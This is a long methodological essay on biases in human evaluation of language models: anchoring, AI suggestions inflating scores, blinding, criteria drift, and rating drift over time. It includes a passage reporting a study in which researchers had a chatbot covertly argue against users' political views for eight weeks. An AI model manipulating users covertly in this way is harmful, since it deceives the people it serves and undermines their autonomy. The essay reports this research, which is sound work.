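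People who had read arguments for both sides were 73% accurate overall, against 69% for those who had not, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. Their stated probabilities were somewhat less well calibrated on a standard measure. Showing both sides seems to reduce deference, but people who defer less to a model that is usually right will also reject some good answers. A possible £6 bonus had no significant effect.

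The wording of what evaluators judge can also affect their judgements. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, collected 2,400 judgements of factual claims in plain, emotional, authoritative and other wordings. People's acceptance of false claims varied with the wording (p = 0.038), but the researchers found no reliable difference for true claims. An organiser can use the same neutral wording for every question, but can't reword the model's answers without changing what the evaluator has to judge.

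### Example ratings and other people's scores

Organisers often show evaluators a graded example so that everyone uses the scale in the same way, but the example can also anchor their ratings. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested this on an earlier generation of chatbots in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They asked 77 online workers to rate the readability and coherence of 50 sets of replies, using any numbers they liked. For each conversation, about half the workers also saw a standard reply with a score of 100. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on the same screen or on separate screens.

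With both questions on one screen, the average rating was 58.9 without the standard reply and 72.9 with it. With separate screens, the averages were 61.3 and 69.0. Workers who saw the standard reply agreed with each other more in three of the four comparisons. Agreement rose most for coherence on separate screens, from 0.15 to 0.73 on a consistency measure with a maximum of 1.

Santhanam and colleagues read this as a warning that anchoring can look like good agreement. That seems right, but part of the effect may be harmless. When people may use any number, a reference reply scored 100 gives them a shared scale. Without it, two workers who think equally well of a reply may score it 60 and 80. The study was exploratory and always showed the reference reply and its score together, so it can't separate the influence of the number from the usefulness of the example.

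An organiser should probably still give evaluators some examples. They can use several that span the scale, so that no single value dominates, and give different sets to randomly chosen halves of the evaluators. If the two halves grade the same outputs differently, the examples are influencing the scores.

Evaluators have less reason to see a colleague's score for the output they are about to grade. It doesn't explain the scale, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that earlier scores compromise the independence of model judges. If an evaluator has to see a colleague's score, it is better to show it late. In a preregistered experiment from *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after reading background information, and saw an anchor either before or after that information. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value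 when the anchor came first, and 68% of the way when it came afterwards.

### An AI's suggested answer

An evaluator can accept an AI's suggested judgement with one click. Seeing the suggestion also seems to make people less willing to admit that they can't tell. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people working alone with no money at stake answered "I don't know" about 35% of the time. With AI advice, they did so 1% of the time. Paying for accuracy raised this only to 7%, though it did make people more willing to override the advice.

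In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect human annotation. Their preregistered experiment collected 7,000 annotations from 350 people. In the main task, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid and vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that identified the source as AI, or already highlighted on the form.

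Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds when working alone, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the questions that checked their understanding.

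Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed people's labels a great deal. Schroeder and colleagues gave each excerpt to five people and kept the themes that at least three had marked. These majorities endorsed 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when people labeled without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them, depending on the format. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, so a health department using the assisted labels would have formed a different picture of why people got vaccinated.

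Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since a suggestion can point out a theme that a tired reader missed. It is hard to tell on a task this subjective. But even if every change were an improvement, the labels would no longer be an independent check on GPT-4.

### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with an answer key made by people. If those people saw the model's labels while making the key, some of the key is copied from the model, which inflates the model's score. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the key made by unassisted people and 0.79 against the key made by people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

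An invented example shows how this works. Suppose one person labels each item, and people working alone would agree with model A on 70% of items. Now show them A's label first, and suppose that on a share $d$ of items, chosen without regard to whether A is right, they simply accept it. On the rest they judge as before. The measured agreement is then

$$d + (1 - d) \times 0.70$$

If evaluators defer to the model on 40% of items, its score rises from 70% to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 82%, even though the model has not improved.

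The same key also lowers the scores of competing models. Suppose model B agrees with unassisted people on 75% of items, so it is the better of the two, and agrees with A on 65%. B gets 65% right on the 40% of items where the key copies A, and 75% right on the rest. Its score is therefore 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 71%. A appears to lead by eleven points when it should trail by five.

Under the same formula, people would have to defer on roughly 70% to 80% of the suggested themes to produce the rise from 40% to 81–87% in the New York excerpts. This is only a rough guide, because those figures come from majority votes, and a majority can swing more sharply than its individual members.

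More agreement among the evaluators doesn't fix the problem, since they all saw the same suggestions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways evaluation with language models goes wrong, calls this the "rubber-stamp effect". It proposes comparing labels people made from scratch with labels they only verified, and planting known errors among the suggestions to see whether reviewers catch them.

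### Who catches the errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

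Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for a random half of participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven tables. That is reassuring about first impressions, although three tables are a very short history compared with weeks of use. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect either.

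Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This evidently discouraged both justified and careless rejections, since these participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This may partly be because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which rewarded distrust. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so with a model that is right 95% of the time, their scepticism could easily make them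 less accurate.

An organiser can measure evaluators' existing attitudes to AI beforehand, though they can't withhold or randomise them. They can then divide sceptics and enthusiasts evenly between the models being compared and check whether the two groups reach different verdicts. Selecting only sceptics would replace one preconception with another.

### Grading before seeing the suggestion

The obvious remedy is to have evaluators grade before they see the model's suggestion, if they see it at all. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a University of New Hampshire essay on combining people with model judges, bases its case for this on a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, which found that people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong.

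An evaluator's first grade has to be saved before the suggestion appears, because people shift their grades towards it afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI's advice, and then assessed again. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's value, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. An organiser who keeps only the final grade therefore loses most of the benefit of asking for an initial one.

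The same essay objects that grading before seeing the suggestion removes its influence but also leaves people without help. People are not good at reducing a long answer to one number under complicated rules, and two people working alone may read the rules differently or overlook different things.

There is evidence that unaided people miss many correct labels. *WhoSaidIt*, a 2026 annotation project, asked people to label what a text reveals about its writer, and showed them a model's labels only after they had given their own. When an expert later reviewed the disputed cases, the labels people had applied were over 90% correct for eight of the nine categories. But people had often found only about half of the correct labels, and the model had found some of the ones they missed. Disputed cases are the hard ones, so this exaggerates how much people miss in general. The expert was also settling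 disagreements between people and the model, which may have pulled the final labels towards the model's.

People do not always rubber-stamp suggestions either. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos accepted only 24% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged, though its structure may still have influenced their work. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found that suggestions improved the coverage of a detailed linguistic annotation without a worthwhile gain in speed. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried having two annotators label emotions in texts without seeing the model's labels, then went back to having them correct its output. Agreement with the model had been 70–80% when the annotators could see its labels, but this figure is hard to interpret for the reasons above.

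The objection is strongest when the evaluator lacks the knowledge to judge. In the 192-person experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people's answers before they consulted the model were right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Those answers were independent of the model but too often wrong to serve as an answer key. In such cases the organiser needs a more knowledgeable evaluator, and changing the order of the steps will not help.

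If an evaluator can do the task, the objection supports showing them the model's suggestion only after their first grade. The organiser can save that grade, reveal the suggestion, and let the evaluator change the grade if they can point to something they missed in the output or source. A second person can settle the remaining disagreements without knowing which label came from the model. The first grades then show how far the model agrees with independent people, while the revised grades are probably better for other uses, such as training a different system. If the first grades have too many gaps to serve as an answer key, the organiser can use the revised ones but should report the model's score against both.

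This takes longer than reviewing suggestions, though the difference may be smaller than it looks, since the suggestions saved no time in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. An organiser short of money can grade a random sample this way and use it to estimate the inflation in the rest.

Even when evaluators are judging the model's reply itself, they can work out their own answer before reading it. In the lease example, they would first read the lease and write down how much notice the tenant must give, and when. They will then notice much more easily if the reply leaves out a condition they wrote down.

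### A blinding checklist

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a judgement. An organiser can work through these steps before the first output appears:

- Replace model names with random codes and change the codes between batches. Check file names, logos and page layouts for clues.
- Tell evaluators not to ask the model what it is, and set aside any conversation in which it names itself or its maker.
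- Give everyone the same instructions. Leave out the model's benchmark results, its release date and what the team hopes to find.
- Use example ratings from across the scale, and give different sets to random halves of the evaluators.
- Hide all earlier scores and AI suggestions until the evaluator has saved a first grade that they can't edit.
- Offer "can't tell" as a grade, and count how often people use it.
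- If evaluators will review suggestions, plant some errors, including ones that take understanding to spot.
- Ask each evaluator beforehand what they have heard about the models, how much they have used them and what they think of AI in general. Keep the answers with their grades.
- Afterwards, ask them to guess which model they judged and to explain the guess.

The rule about asking a model its name is necessary because models often answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked this of anonymous models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two unnamed models and vote for one. They used the replies to trace 64 unreleased models to their makers, and failed to trace only 14 others. The site discards votes from conversations where a model reveals its identity.

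A model's style can also reveal which model it is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With a different set of four models, accuracy was still above 90% when the models were told to keep their answers short or avoid formatting. Rewriting or translating the texts with another model did not bring accuracy below 90% either. The classifier was less accurate at telling apart four sizes of the same model, at 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing, so blinding probably works better for comparing versions of one model than for comparing rival models.

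Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. The study didn't test whether they could tell one AI from another, which is probably harder. Still, an evaluator who has worked with a model every day for months may well recognize it from a paragraph, and these are often the people developers most want to ask.

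The guesses at the end of the checklist show how serious the problem is. If 32 of 40 evaluators correctly name which of two models they judged, the blinding has failed and the organiser should report the result as unblinded. It helps to ask evaluators the reason for their guess, because some may have guessed correctly without recognising the style, by assuming that the better answers came from the model they already admire.

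When an evaluator is checking facts, someone else can extract the claims from the model's reply and show only those, to keep its style from influencing the evaluator. A page of warm, well-organised advice about a lease might become "two months' notice is enough", which the evaluator can check against the lease with few clues about which model wrote it. This won't work for judging whether advice is clear or kind, because the evaluator then needs to read the model's own words.

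## Setting grading criteria when the outputs change them

An organiser can hide a model's name and a colleague's scores from evaluators, but they still have to read the outputs, and doing so can change the criteria they grade by, which is known as criteria drift. Someone who starts out checking only whether answers about leases are correct may notice, ten answers in, that they have begun marking down those that don't name the clause they rely on. They are then grading the tenth answer more strictly than the first without having decided to.

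Shankar and colleagues, who coined the term "criteria drift," describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading them.

### The study behind the term

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. The tool then drafts several checks for each criterion, some as short programs and some as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best matches those grades.

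Nine practitioners each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe them in one sentence each, and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine participants both added criteria and reinterpreted the ones they had. They added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. The hashtag rule also turned out to be unclear. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it listed without the symbol.

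Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. This helped one of them find rules that weren't in the prompt, but that participant's criteria still changed with further grading.

Close observation of nine people can show that criteria drift happens and what forms it takes, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%, and this sample was not random. The researchers took the first nine suitable people who answered a Twitter post about "who validates the validators", a question likely to attract people who already had doubts about their own evaluations. Each had one short session, usually on the same task.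 Nobody independently measured output quality, so the study can't show whether the revised criteria were better than the originals.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine grading criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people can't establish that, although they note that teachers also revise their grading criteria as they see more students' work.

A grade can change even when the criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The two overall ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. This doesn't contradict the EvalGen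 study, because Zhang and colleagues gave participants a fixed list of eight qualities. An organiser needs a written record of the criteria, because grades alone don't show whether the criteria have changed.

### What people add after reading outputs

Researchers can see how outputs change people's criteria by asking for the criteria before and after showing them outputs. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* with five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models. Each participant read a request, such as one for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read answers from three models and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

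Before seeing any answers, the experts mostly wrote criteria about substance, such as dietitians' limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. After reading the answers, they paid more attention to presentation. Dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but added an average of 4.2 afterwards.

Some of the new criteria responded to faults. One dietitian read an answer that recommended diets they considered harmful and added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other criteria described something an answer had done well. One answer opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should give this verdict right away. Experts, lay users and models all added criteria based on what answers did well, so their lists became more alike. The models rarely added criteria about what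 the answers lacked.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they were seeing real drift or something like overfitting, where a system fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study design can't show which it was. Everyone wrote criteria in the same order, and no group spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without any answers to read, so participants may have added some criteria just because they had more time to think. The researchers also didn't test whether the later criteria led to more reliable grades.

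In the three-round study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators had criteria from the start but often didn't grade by them. They tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One called a clear and complete answer "too brief". They also merged criteria that the form kept separate, for instance by treating correctness as a matter of depth, or relevance as a matter of consistency. An evaluator who does this may fill in a dozen boxes but is giving only one or two overall impressions.

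It is less clear that the evaluators came to grade this way over time. There were only three of them, and the researchers changed the questions and the grading form in every round. The researchers also had to drop the first round's ratings of references because of a copying error, so there is no baseline for measuring a trend in those ratings. The study is better evidence that people given written criteria don't always use them.

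Some researchers now deliberately derive criteria from outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a tool for scoring large sets of texts such as essays or patient records. A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one. Attune collects those reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can then edit the criteria, correct individual scores or write rules.

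Eight experts in fields including medicine and law tried Attune. They quickly came to trust its criteria and rarely looked at them again after first inspecting them. One expert liked having criteria based on the actual essays, because using a rubric written beforehand had tended to make the expert grade the first few harshly.

Participants based some of this trust on a mistaken inference. When they added a criterion of their own and found that none of the texts met it, they took this as reassurance that Attune's list was complete. But the list may need to include a quality that every text lacks. If no essay in a class considers an objection, a teacher can't learn from comparing the essays that they should consider one. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can find only qualities that some of the texts show, and warn that its criteria could create a false sense of objectivity.

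In the researchers' own tests, Attune's scores matched expert scores more often when it had an outside standard to follow. On 86 simulated emergency patients, the match rate rose from 60% without guidance to 86% after the researchers entered written triage rules. On 500 student essays, it rose from 18% to 58%.

### Discovery or accommodation

These findings support two readings of criteria drift. In one, people discover what mattered to them all along. The participants who disagreed about "#Nike" hadn't considered the case until they saw it, and an instruction that two people interpret in opposite ways needs clarifying. In another example, from *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for a column of totals in a sales spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. The person would surely prefer formulas, which update when the sales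 figures change, but may not think to say so until they compare the two.

In the other reading, people lower or reshape the standard to suit what the model produces. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" is an example, if the only reason was that the model often fell short of "all". Another is rewarding long lists of references because the models supply them. This can bias a comparison, because a standard fitted to one model's typical outputs will favour that model.

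A single revision can add both useful and unsuitable criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that learns criteria from experts' comments on documents. With repeated refinement, the system covered more of the criteria in a reference list, but in some domains it also added more criteria that were excessive or inappropriate. An organiser should therefore test each changed criterion separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole revision.

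### Two tests for a revised criterion

The first test is to ask people who know the task but have seen none of the outputs. The organiser shows them the request and the old and new wording of a criterion, without saying which came first, and asks which wording would serve the user better. People can often recognise a real requirement when they read it, even if they would not have thought of it in advance.

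People also tend to endorse anything that sounds reasonable, so the list should include decoys, such as a rule that every answer must cite five sources. An 80% acceptance rate for the revised criteria is good evidence if the outsiders accept only 20% of the decoys, but very weak evidence if they accept 75%.

The second test is to apply the revised criteria to another model's outputs. People who have seen neither the criteria nor the first model's outputs sort the new outputs into good and bad, and the organiser then checks which version of the criteria agrees with them more often. Suppose that on the first model's outputs, such people agree with the original criteria 70% of the time and with the revised ones 85%. If the revised criteria reach 82% on the second model, against 70% for the originals, the revision probably generalises. If they reach only 69%, it was probably fitted to the first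 model.

A criterion doesn't fail this test just because every output from the second model meets it. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that all attempts may legitimately satisfy a safety requirement, and it would be foolish to delete the requirement for that reason.

Their results show why it helps to use more than one model. They had an automatic system revise the grading criteria for 259 spreadsheet tasks, once using a single model's attempt at each task and once using attempts from three model families. The system changed the criteria for 30 tasks when it used one model and for 29 when it used three families, but only nine tasks were in both groups. The criteria revised using three families covered 48.6% of the fixes the benchmark required, up from 38.5%. Revisions based on one model brought no such gain.

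Different models can still share a fault. Some revisions based on outputs from three model families changed the criteria to allow a mistake that all three had made. Asking people who have seen no outputs guards against this better, so both tests are worth running on any criterion that could change the result.

### Write, pilot, freeze and regrade

The organiser can let evaluators learn from some of the outputs and keep the rest for a fair measurement. Before anyone reads anything, the organiser divides the outputs at random into a pilot set and a held-out set, with every model in both, and puts the held-out set away. The work then goes in this order:

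1. Write the criteria blind. People who know the subject work from the request and any source documents, without seeing an output. For each criterion they write down what counts as a pass, how much it weighs and why the user would care. Szymanski and colleagues also recommend starting with experts at this stage, though nobody has yet tested their full workflow in practice.

2. Grade the pilot set. Evaluators grade each criterion separately, with model names hidden and the models' outputs mixed together. One EvalGen participant thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which seems a sensible minimum. Evaluators note anything the criteria miss on a separate sheet and leave the criteria alone until they have finished.

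3. Revise the criteria, preferably before anyone has added up the models' scores. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) offers a useful rule: keep or strengthen each existing criterion, and add a new one only where expert feedback exposes a gap. The rule needs an exception for criteria that demand something the task doesn't require. An organiser should be able to loosen these, but for a reason found in the task and not because the models keep failing.

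4. Freeze the criteria. The organiser saves a dated version that nobody can edit, including the weights. Hasanbeig and colleagues also store a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it.

5. Regrade the whole pilot set from scratch, with the earlier grades hidden. Otherwise evaluators may copy their old grades for the sake of consistency, as the EvalGen participant did. Because the outputs are the same, new outputs can't explain any change in the scores.

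6. Grade the held-out set with the frozen criteria and report this as the main result. The evaluators shaped the criteria around the pilot outputs, so the pilot scores may flatter whichever model had the most influence.

Separating grading from revising the criteria also makes the work easier. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of a tool for writing rubrics and using them to revise essays, one participant found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at once.

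People's grades vary even when their criteria stay the same, so regrading won't perfectly isolate the effect of the new criteria. To estimate roughly how much the grades would have changed anyway, the organiser can have some evaluators regrade a random part of the pilot set with the old criteria. Evaluators can still change how they interpret the criteria after the wording is fixed, so a long grading run also needs the statistical checks for a moving standard described in the next section.

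Regrading with a model judge costs less, but the judge may not respond to the changed criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with one model and 32.2% with another. Before relying on a model judge, an organiser can reverse a few criteria and check whether its verdicts flip.

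### The log and the rules for reopening

For every change to the criteria, the log should record:

- the old and new wording, the date and who proposed the change
- which output prompted it, and which model wrote that output
- why the change matters to the user
- whether it makes the criterion stricter or looser
- what the people who had seen no outputs thought of it
- each model's pilot score before and after

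The organiser can fill in the model names once blinding no longer matters. An outsider can then see whether most of the new criteria came from one model's outputs, or whether every loosened criterion helped the same model.

A few problems can justify reopening a frozen criterion. It may contain a factual error, or the facts may have changed, as when a new law alters the notice a tenant must give. Evaluators may be unable to apply it because they interpret it differently and the source doesn't make clear which reading is right. Or the held-out set may reveal a serious harm that no criterion covers, which the organiser should report immediately, whatever happens to the scores.

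A surprising ranking isn't a good reason to reopen a criterion, and neither is a feeling that the criterion has become too strict. If the organiser reopens one, they should save a new version and regrade every output from every model, not only the outputs that prompted the change. They also need a new held-out set, because the old one has now helped shape the criteria.

A new version of the model doesn't by itself justify new criteria. The organiser can grade it with the frozen criteria first, so that its score is comparable with the old version's. If the new version fails in ways nobody foresaw, the organiser can run another pilot to revise the criteria, then grade both versions again.

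### One added criterion and two rankings

A single revision to the criteria can matter a great deal. In an invented example, models A and B each answer the same 40 pilot questions from tenants about their leases. The organiser starts with three equally weighted blind criteria. After the pilot, the evaluators propose a fourth, that an answer should name the clause it relies on.

| Criterion | Model A passes | Model B passes |
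|---|---|---|
| Gives the right notice period | 85% | 80% |
| States any conditions | 70% | 65% |
| Uses plain language | 90% | 80% |
| Average of the three blind criteria | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Names the clause it relies on | 40% | 90% |
| Average of all four | 71.3% | 78.8% |

A led by 6.7 points and now trails by 7.5, although neither model's answers have changed. In general, suppose A leads by $d$ points on $k$ equally weighted criteria, and B leads by $g$ points on a new one with the same weight. A's new lead is

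$$\frac{kd - g}{k + 1}$$

B therefore overtakes A whenever $g$ is greater than $kd$, which here is 20 points. Its lead on the new criterion is 50.

The organiser asks some housing advisers who have seen none of the answers whether naming the clause is useful. They agree that it is, because the tenant can look it up, so the criterion seems to be a real discovery. But one of them points out that a reference helps only if the clause supports the answer. The organiser adds this condition, and the evaluators check every reference against the lease. A now passes 35% of the time and B 50%, because 16 of the 36 clauses that B cited didn't support its answer.

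With the stricter wording, A passes 112 of 160 (70.0%) and B passes 110 of 160 (68.8%), a difference far too small to call either one better. B's clear win under the looser wording depended on giving credit for references that nobody had checked.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes an automated method for adding and pruning grading criteria. For a question about the anaesthetic lidocaine, the method added ten criteria and later removed three whose scoring had created misleading distinctions between two models' answers. In another medical example, it removed criteria that had rewarded hedging over clarity. In both cases, the list was closest to a human expert's after the pruning.

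In the lease example, the organiser would freeze the stricter wording, regrade the pilot set and then grade the held-out answers. Ideally, the organiser would report the held-out result twice, once with the three blind criteria and once with all four. If A wins on the three criteria but ties on all four, readers who don't care about clause references can use the three-criteria result, while those who plan to check the lease can use the four-criteria result.

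## Measuring and correcting drift over a long session

Even if the wording of the grading criteria is frozen, evaluators can apply it more generously in week four than in week one. If the average grade rises over those weeks, the model may have improved or the evaluators may have become more lenient. The organiser can't tell which from the grades alone, and so has to build extra comparisons into the schedule before the first session.

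### What repeated exposure changes

The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues shows that people's ratings of a model can rise with repeated use even if the model has no stored information about them. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking the model for relationship advice, then rated it. For one group, the model kept nothing from one day to the next. For the second, it received summaries of the earlier conversations. For the third, it received a summary of a survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

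Without personalisation, ratings of the model's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth. Participants' sense of closeness to the model rose slightly faster. The personalised groups showed similar trends. Since the model without personalisation started afresh every day, it could not have adapted to its user over time. The participants probably changed instead, becoming either more generous in their ratings or better at asking for advice.

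Participants rated the replies no more appropriate on day five than on day one, so exposure did not raise every rating. The study had no group that first used the model on day five, and each day had its own topic, so easier topics could explain some of the rise. The analysis excluded about a tenth of participants, who completed the first session but not the rest. If they liked the model less, the true rise was probably smaller.

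Over longer periods, exposure can push ratings of different models in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to produce versions ranging from warm and sociable to cold and formal. Participants rated their version after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

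In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. A one-day test would have overstated the lasting advantage of warmth nearly threefold. Helpfulness ratings did not reliably differ between warm and cold versions, and this did not change over the month. An organiser therefore can't use a drift estimate from one model or question to correct the grades of another.

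Some early drift may come from an earlier frame of reference wearing off. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion tried a new one for several weeks. Their ratings of the new one were often closest to their ratings of their own companion in the first week, then moved away. Drift can also come from novelty wearing off. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short chats with a chatbot over three weeks and felt less attracted to it over time.

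### Changes within a run of ratings

Ratings can also change when evaluators only read and never talk to a model. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, found that people give more positive evaluations later in a sequence. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, 168 students read and rated ten short stories in random order, one a day. They tended to rate each story more highly than the one before, and they found the task increasingly easy. The researchers think the students mistook this ease for a quality of the stories. The students did not believe their ratings had become more favourable.

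Random order spreads the extra leniency evenly over the stories, which keeps comparisons between them fair, but the overall average is still higher than it would have been on the first day.

Annotators who look for offensive content may also become less strict. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) includes a study in which people became significantly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on, though the effect was small. They may have grown tired, got used to the language, or learned to apply the definition more carefully.

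Long runs of identical labels can be a sign of tiredness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run for each of three annotators grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9 as they worked. For two of them, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This suggests inattention, but three annotators are too few to show how common the pattern is.

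Labels can also change because annotators learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study in which people labelled the same texts before and after the main task. A changed label shows that the annotator's judgement has changed, but someone has to check the text to find out whether the new label is better.

The previous item can also affect a rating. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) reports evidence of this in three datasets. A poor item can raise the next rating by contrast, or lower it because the bad impression lingers. If every evaluator sees the items in the same order, averaging their ratings will not remove this effect.

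### Long exposure does not move every belief

Weeks of exposure to a chatbot that argues for one side may do little to change what people believe. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who had already used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

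Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

Part of the reason is that participants received very little of the covert treatment. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. But low exposure doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet the effect on them was no larger. Timing also favored the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. In a separate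 test about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 after three weeks.

This is good evidence against assuming that time with a model will gradually change every opinion. It is weaker evidence about evaluators, who have to judge the model's performance and see more of it at every turn. In the four weeks before the covert persuasion began, participants' average rating of their experience with the chatbot rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42. Velez and colleagues had no comparison group for these changes, but they fit the pattern in the five-day study. People's opinion of a model may shift more easily than their opinions on the subjects they discuss with it.

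The contrast between 1 point and 21 means that hours of use are a poor measure of exposure. An organiser's log should also record what happened, such as a long argument about whether an answer was right, because one such exchange shortly before a rating may affect that rating more than weeks of routine use.

### Checks to build into the schedule

A hidden repeat is an output that an evaluator grades again later without being told it is a repeat. Since the output hasn't changed, any difference in the grades must come from the evaluator. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who scored the same AI reply 87 one time and 54 another. It also notes that widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so many existing datasets can't support this check.

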